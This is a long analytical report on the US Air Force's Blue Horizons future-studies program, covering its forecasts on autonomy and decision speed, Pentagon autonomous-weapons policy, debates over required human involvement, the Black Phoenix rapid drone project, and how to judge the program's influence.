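Machines therefore find, fix and track the target, while people choose it and fire. At these speeds, people still have time to make that choice. At high altitude the fighters cover about 17 nautical miles a minute, so a gap of 150 miles gives the crew nearly nine minutes, or about six if the bomber keeps flying toward them. Long-range enemy missiles would shorten this time. Even so, the study's most detailed example is far from an OODA point, and better sensors give the crew more time to think.

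The second student paper, *Global Strike 2035* (Lussier, 2012), also relied on people. It described how American commanders in Iraq in 2003 cut the time needed to attack mobile targets from days to minutes by putting intelligence analysts, pilots and special forces liaison officers in one cell with shared software. This is good evidence that much of the delay came from coordination between offices and only part of it from the limits of human thought, but it does not show that the same methods could cut minutes to seconds. Bowman argued that the speeds of 2035 would be "beyond human capabilities" and that software would have to execute many responses automatically.

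Lussier wanted a commander responsible only for conventional global strike, supported by a center that would combine intelligence from around the world and by cells of two or three people in the regional commands. If an enemy disrupted communications, portable devices would relay one another's messages and an aircraft would take over as a backup command post. The need remained in May 2026, when the Mitchell Institute (2026) called the Air Force's tactical command and control "brittle" against a strong enemy and recommended a mobile network of cheap aircraft, ground sensors and tankers with communications relays.

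### Virtual assistants in 2025 and 2026

The 2012 officers recommended investing in artificial intelligence, virtual assistants and "intelligence augmentation" (software that helps people think) to make decisions better and faster. They also wanted self-repairing intelligence networks and cheap, expendable aircraft. They gave no cost figures and did not define what a virtual assistant would do.

The Air Force got its assistants early. In June 2024 it opened an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, to its personnel for unclassified work, and in December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil for the whole department. The officers had imagined more than help with writing memos. An Air Force experiment in 2025 came closer to their idea, with software that proposed plans to battle managers in about ten seconds. Major General Robert Claude reported afterward that not all of the plans were workable. In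 a later trial, according to the Air Force, the best software produced workable plans more often than people did.

Datafighting most resembles Maven, a Pentagon system that began in 2017 by picking out objects in drone video. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites press reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude model inside Maven during the 2026 war with Iran, and that AI helped produce targets faster. People still decided what to do with those targets. The group also points to targeting errors in the same operations and doubts that analysts had time to assess the recommendations. The officers of 2012 had expected software to improve quality and speed together, but when targets are produced faster, each one can get less care.

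### Reliability, mistakes and command

On the slide about the OODA point, the officers asked how reliable machine-made decisions must be, how machine mistakes differ from human ones, and what command is "in a world run by algorithms". They also worried that American culture might lead the United States to choose differently from other nations, leaving one side at a disadvantage. They did not answer these questions. The Pentagon gave partial answers in Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomous weapons, issued on November 21, 2012.

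The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* replaced the first version in January 2023. It grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group but, according to Breaking Defense, no major new limits. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, with exceptions for some supervised defensive systems. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop.

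The directive requires realistic testing but sets no figure for reliability. A single figure would be hard to choose, because the standard has to depend on how rare the targets are and on what happens after the software flags a vehicle. Suppose software examines 10,000 vehicles, ten of them missile launchers. If it recognizes nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will flag nine launchers and about 100 harmless vehicles. More than 90 percent of its alarms will be false, even though it classifies about 99 percent of the vehicles correctly. An analyst who checks each alarm can catch many of these errors, but a weapon that attacks every flagged vehicle would strike about 100 harmless ones.

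The 2012 directive listed human error alongside software faults and enemy cyber attacks as causes of failure. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, engineers can usually trace a mistake in older air defense software to a written rule, but a machine-learning model develops its own rules from examples and can give wrong answers with high confidence when conditions change. A model trained on overhead images of Houston may do badly over Russia. In a swarm, a fault in shared software can also appear in every aircraft at once, unlike a mistake made by one tired crew.

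The Department of Defense requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to follow the law of war and use "appropriate care". It also requires controls that show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch functions off. These rules keep people responsible, but they barely cover software that recommends a target to an officer and does not fire the weapon itself. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software kill chain as a weapon system. The 2012 officers had come close to this view when they called the air operations center of 2035 a "major future weapons system".

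The imbalance between nations that they feared is hard to find in American policy. An American company, Anthropic, did refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

### Should the law set a minimum?

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year afterward. On June 12, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and urged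 clearer definitions, because people confuse autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones and with "agentic warfare". As DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) pointed out, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the existing rules, so outsiders can hardly judge how well they work.

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement by law. A person would have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react immediately. The group argues that on-the-loop supervision fails in practice because operators trust the machine too readily and have too little time to question it. It also wants Congress to act before the armed forces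 depend on weapons that would be hard to change.

The argument against a fixed minimum is that it could lead to more deaths and lost battles. Hegseth has called for the adoption of AI at "wartime speed", and the Pentagon has in effect judged delay to be riskier than incomplete safeguards. The group that proposes the minimum concedes that autonomy lets forces process more data and decide faster. It considers lost communications the strongest military argument, because a drone without a link to its operator must act alone or give up its mission. It adds that such a drone is also the most dangerous if it makes a mistake, since nobody can call it back.

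A five-second pause seems too short to achieve much by itself. At that pace one operator could approve 720 attacks an hour, and even a minute was not enough for the Patriot crew of 2003. The exemption already covers the defensive cases where seconds matter most, so the law could require a longer pause for many of the other attacks. The waiver may be more useful, because a commander who wanted weapons to attack without human approval would have to decide that beforehand and take responsibility for it. This would partly answer the 2012 question about command.

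### Control, Deny, Project

Sixteen students from the Air War College and twelve from Air Command and Staff College carried out the 2013 study. General Norton Schwartz, then chief of staff, had asked for an assessment of two alternate futures. In Air University's *Blue Horizons 13* (2014), the students concluded that by 2035 the United States could no longer dominate everywhere. Rivals would catch up, and the missiles and sensors that keep an opponent out would cost less than the means of getting past them.

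The students proposed a strategy called "Control, Deny, Project". The United States would control a zone stretching from Perth and Guam across the Pacific, the Arctic and the Americas to Europe and West Africa. In East Asia and the western Pacific it would settle for mutual denial, in which neither side can dominate. It would project power into the Indian Ocean region when necessary, without staying there permanently.

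Since missiles would threaten forward bases, large aircraft would release swarms from a distance. The students expected "increasingly remote, robotic, cheap, swift and small sensors and munitions", a phrase that repeats the five adjectives used in 2007. They hoped these swarms, together with hypersonic aircraft and better drones, could keep watch over wide areas without nearby bases.

This plan needs a great deal of autonomy. Distant operators would struggle to steer every machine in a large swarm, and an enemy would try to jam their signals. But the students mentioned autonomy only in a clause near the end, listing "the nature and limits of autonomy" among the problems still to address. None of the seven student papers from that year listed in Air University's *2013 Research Papers* (2017) has autonomy in its title. The program was also unsure when AI would matter. The 2013 briefing placed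 AI among the forces shaping the "far future", but the report published in March 2014 moved it to an earlier stage, beside cheap cyber tools and networks.

*The Brain Computer Interface Future* (Moore, 2013), a student paper, called for a strategy on devices that connect a brain directly to a computer. If they worked well enough, such devices could provide the "faster human" that the 2012 officers had listed as an option, along with machine decisions and authority delegated in advance. So far, implants have let a small number of paralyzed people control a cursor in medical trials, which is far from helping a healthy officer respond to a missile in time.

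The Pentagon has moved much further on cheap machines. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it plans to bring its scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters, whose approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange". Each service will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The students of 2013 saw low cost mainly as an advantage for those trying to keep American forces out, but the new command is supposed to use low cost against those opponents. The command still needs authority from Congress, and the Pentagon wants it to reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027.

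## The fellowship since 2015 and the program's influence on Air Force planning

Blue Horizons began as an elective in which students did research alongside their regular courses. According to Air University, General Mark Welsh, then chief of staff, made it a separate ten-month program in 2015. Its fellows now miss most of the regular course at the two colleges but still receive credit for professional education. The program has also shrunk. It had 54 students in 2007 and 28 in 2013, and Air University's *Blue Horizons Fellowship* lists 12 to 15 officers per class, drawn from the Air Force and the Space Force.

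### From papers to prototypes

The chief of staff still chooses the subject each year. The fellows form small teams, and each team takes on a problem within that subject. They study strategy, technology, geopolitics and program management, and travel to military commands, national laboratories, startups and defense contractors. A team's prototype can be a machine, a new kind of organization or a new way of fighting. At the end of the year the fellows brief the chief of staff and the chief of space operations, who heads the Space Force.

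The fellows also learn to present forecasts as stories. Air University's *USAF Center for Strategy & Technology Articles* describes courses taught with Useful Fiction, a company founded by the writers August Cole and P. W. Singer. Cheater had already used the technique in 2007, in the opening scene about the car near the market. A general may remember a story longer than a slide, and writing one requires the author to work out who does what and when.

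Fiction can mislead because added detail makes an event seem more likely while making it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a break in relations cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. Officers who brief with fiction therefore need to state the scenario's probability separately.

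Outsiders see much less of this work than they did of the early studies. Air University warns that the fellowship may not suit officers who want to concentrate on academic papers, and applicants must be eligible for top secret clearance with access to restricted intelligence. The public reports at the top of the center's list date from 2010 to 2013. Air University's *2026 Fellows* gives biographies of twelve majors and one lieutenant colonel but does not list their projects. Three graduated from the Air Force's test pilot school, and others come from cyber operations, satellite control, aircraft maintenance and logistics. The lieutenant colonel, Patrick Highland, has a doctorate in industrial engineering and has researched how people trust autonomous systems in dangerous situations.

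### Black Phoenix, a drone in a day

The Air Force did publicize one project, in 2024. Three fellows, Colonel Dustin Thomas and Lieutenant Colonels Jordan Atkins and Peter Dyrud, called their team Black Phoenix. King (2024) reports in an Air Force news story, *AF researchers design, build, fly autonomous aircraft in 24 hours*, that they chose to work on the service's inability to quickly change its small drones to suit a new threat, a new technology or a particular mission.

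The team went to Titan Dynamics, a small aerospace company whose software designs airframes. An officer enters the weight, power, dimensions and payload, and the software produces an aerodynamic body in less than ten minutes. 3D printers then make the parts, and the team fits them around off-the-shelf electronics and motors. In March 2024 the fellows tried the method in the Middle East with Task Force 99, an Air Force unit that experiments with drones. A photograph in Air Combat Command's *Task Force-99 leads change in drone development, employment* shows a fellow there with a mock medical payload.

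The team could then go from design to flight in just under 48 hours, according to *Air Force team designs, 3D prints, launches new drone* (Slayton, 2024). A few weeks later, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, it did so in less than 24. The aircraft weighed eight pounds and was meant to carry supplies to an airman stranded behind enemy lines. The team tested six designs that week. Some crashed, but the payload and flight hardware were almost undamaged, so the officers only had to print a new body for $20 to $50.

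These are good results for three officers in one academic year. However, King doesn't say how many flights or crashes there were, and the repair cost leaves out labor, printers and electronics. The 24-hour figure measures how fast a team can adapt a design, which was the aim, but it is a poor guide to how many drones the Air Force could make. For comparison, Ukraine built more than a million in 2024. The advance was mostly in design and manufacture. The aircraft flew autonomously, but neither King nor Slayton explains which decisions the software made in flight.

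Both accounts appeared before the team briefed the secretary of the Air Force and the chief of staff that May, so they cannot show whether the service adopted the method. Four other teams finished projects that year. An air force has much more reason to publicize a project that ends with a colonel launching an aircraft by hand than one that failed or concerned a secret weakness, so outsiders cannot estimate how often the fellowship succeeds from the one visible project in five.

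### Four planning studies and their debts

Air University states that the program's older annual studies "serve as an input" to Air Force wargames that test future forces, the exploration of new technology, strategic planning guidance, scenarios for the Pentagon's periodic defense review, and requirements for new equipment. It does not name a game, scenario or requirement that changed as a result, and a study could serve as an input even if planners rejected it.

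A citation in an official document is somewhat better evidence, since it shows that the planners at least had the study. A recommendation that the Air Force later adopted shows that the officers and the service agreed, but the service may have taken the idea from elsewhere. The most convincing evidence would be testimony from decision-makers that a Blue Horizons study led them to a particular decision, preferably supported by documents from the time.

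Citations are the easiest sign of influence to look for. *Technology Horizons* (U.S. Air Force, 2010) came from the office of the chief scientist, Werner Dahm, and set research priorities for the next two decades. *Air Force Strategy Study 2020–2030* (Shaud, 2011) answered the chief of staff's question about what capabilities the country would need from the service by 2030. John Shaud, a retired general, directed the Air Force Research Institute, another part of Air University. *Global Horizons* (U.S. Air Force, 2013) was a later chief scientist's study of how to benefit from the $1.4 trillion that the world then spent on research each year. *Air Force Global Futures Report* (U.S. Air Force, 2023) came from Air Force Futures, a headquarters office, and described four possible worlds in 2040.

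| Study | How it differs from Blue Horizons | Trace of Blue Horizons |
|---|---|---|
| *Technology Horizons*, 2010 | Scientists and engineers advise on the research budget | Two items about the 2007 study in the bibliography |
| Shaud, 2011 | A research institute derives broad capabilities from scenarios | The four scenarios of the 2008 study, updated |
| *Global Horizons*, 2013 | Specialists decide where to lead, follow or watch other researchers | None in the reference list |
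| *Global Futures Report*, 2023 | Headquarters staff build scenarios and do not recommend equipment | None in the account of its method |

The strongest evidence of the program's influence is in the 2011 study. According to an appendix, Shaud's team started from the Blue Horizons scenarios for China, Russia, Nigeria and a jihadist insurgency, and rewrote them with newer information on economics, technology and population. The team then used the Delphi method to work out how the United States would respond in each. The scenarios affected the result, because the team derived its five "critical capabilities" from them. But the team worked at the same university that ran Blue Horizons, and the introduction credits the choice of scenarios only to a review of "existing literature". The appendix also repeats a claim that Air Force 2025 had made "enormous contributions" to research and procurement.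 It makes no similar claim for Blue Horizons, and explains only which plans the first Blue Horizons study was supposed to inform.

The bibliography of *Technology Horizons* is about 13 pages long. It includes the 2007 report and a related slide presentation, but not the 2009 summary that ranked the 58 systems. An entry in such a long list shows only that Dahm's office knew of the 2007 study, not what the office took from it.

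*Global Horizons* names the chief scientist's earlier studies as its foundations. It lists John Geis, the former director of CSAT, as a contributor in the group on education and training, not in those on aircraft or command. The study advised the Air Force to lead only in fields central to its missions and to use what others develop in the rest. Skouson had given similar advice about computer vision in 2007, but the idea is too common for the resemblance to show that he influenced the study.

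Headquarters also influenced the students. The two world-order scenarios they examined in 2013 came from the Air Force's strategic assessment. Ten years later, Air Force Futures took its method from the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies. The method sorts futures into continued growth, transformation, constraint and collapse. Air Force Futures' views on weapons had shifted somewhat from the 2008 ranking, in which lasers and microwaves scored very well. In the continued-growth future, advances in directed energy "perpetually appear to be 10 years distant", although such weapons mature in two of the other futures.

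Three of the four studies carry a notice that they do not represent official policy, so a citation in one of them does not show that the program affected the Air Force budget. The wargame reports, planning guidance and requirements that Air University mentions would be better evidence of influence, but the Air Force does not make many of them public.

### Who thought of the uncrewed wingman?

The 2009 summary of the second study recommended that the Air Force buy a greater variety of unmanned systems. Pathfinder, an autonomous jet that flies with crewed aircraft, ranked first in the study's scoring. The Air Force is now developing a similar aircraft, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In April 2024 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first versions. General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025, and Anduril flew its YFQ-44A that October. The Air Force planned to decide on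 production in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, and hoped to have aircraft in service before 2030.

Pathfinder is a good but incomplete match for the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are mainly a cheaper way to bring more missiles to a fight. Pathfinder was also supposed to jam the enemy and direct small drones of its own.

The length of the list partly explains a match. If the Air Force had a one-in-twenty chance of building each of the 58 systems for reasons unrelated to the study, and these chances were independent, the chance that it would build at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>58</sup>, or about 95 percent. Pathfinder is more impressive than a random match because it came first. This suggests that the 2008 team was good at forecasting, but people can forecast a decision correctly without influencing it.

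The idea was also older than the study. Air Force 2025 had recommended uninhabited combat aircraft in 1996, and an experimental one, Boeing's X-45A, flew in 2002. Boeing built it for the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2009, the year Geis and colleagues published their ranking, Air Force headquarters issued its own long-term plan for unmanned aircraft. It described a "loyal wingman" that would accompany a crewed aircraft and help it attack targets or find enemy air defenses.

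The link between the chief scientist's 2010 call for autonomy and the aircraft is easier to trace. The call listed "trusted, highly autonomous decision-making systems" among its grand challenges for research. In the foreword to the published edition, Secretary of the Air Force Michael Donley and Chief of Staff General Norton Schwartz wrote that they were concentrating "a meaningful portion" of the service laboratory's effort on the technologies it identified. In 2013 *Global Horizons* recommended flight tests of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and named the command that should run them. The laboratory flew the XQ-58A, a low-cost uncrewed jet, in 2019, and its Skyborg program first flew software for such aircraft in 2021.

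Shaud's 2011 study called for stealthy autonomous aircraft to supplement the newest crewed fighters. The notes to that passage cite the chief scientist's report and an interview with a general but not Blue Horizons, although the team had certainly read both the report and Blue Horizons. This is slight evidence that the chief scientist's report mattered more.

None of this proves that the chief scientist caused the program either. The XQ-58A first flew nine years after the report, and the laboratory might have built it without the report. When Air Force leaders argued for the new aircraft in the 2020s, they mostly cited China and the price of crewed fighters. But the chief scientist's report came with a public commitment from the two people who ran the service, and the laboratory they directed later built the forerunners. Nothing comparable connects the 2009 ranking to the aircraft, which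 would very probably exist without it. The 2012 officers had recommended spending on AI, but the Air Force's later spending is just as hard to trace to them, because almost every armed force was buying AI by then.

### Influence through graduates

A defender of the program could argue that it influences planning through its graduates, which a search for citations would not detect. Air University calls the graduates the fellowship's "most significant deliverable" and places them in influential jobs. A colonel who learned in 2024 how quickly a team can redesign a drone may buy drones differently in 2030 without ever mentioning Blue Horizons in a document. This argument is plausible, and it fits the present fellowship better than the old studies, because a small class spends a whole year on the work and meets the people in charge.

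The Air Force selects fellows who would probably have done well anyway, so a list of alumni who became generals would mainly be evidence that the selection board had chosen well. Several members of the 2026 class, for example, had already graduated from the Air Force's Weapons School, which trains expert instructors in tactics.

A fairer test would compare fellows with officers who applied and narrowly missed selection. Researchers could follow both groups for ten years and count the senior planning jobs they held, the programs they started and how many of those programs entered service. The samples would be small, since the fellowship has produced roughly 150 graduates since 2015. If half of them reached senior planning jobs, compared with 40 percent of 150 similar officers who were turned down, the difference could still be luck. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about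 one time in twelve, so even a useful effect would be hard to confirm.

Case histories might therefore be more informative than statistics. The Air Force could pick a program that a graduate started and publish the fellowship briefing, the later decision papers and interviews with the officials who approved the money. If the idea first appeared in the briefing, and the officials had been planning something else until the graduate persuaded them, that would be good evidence of influence. Black Phoenix would be a reasonable first case because its three members, date and proposal are already public.
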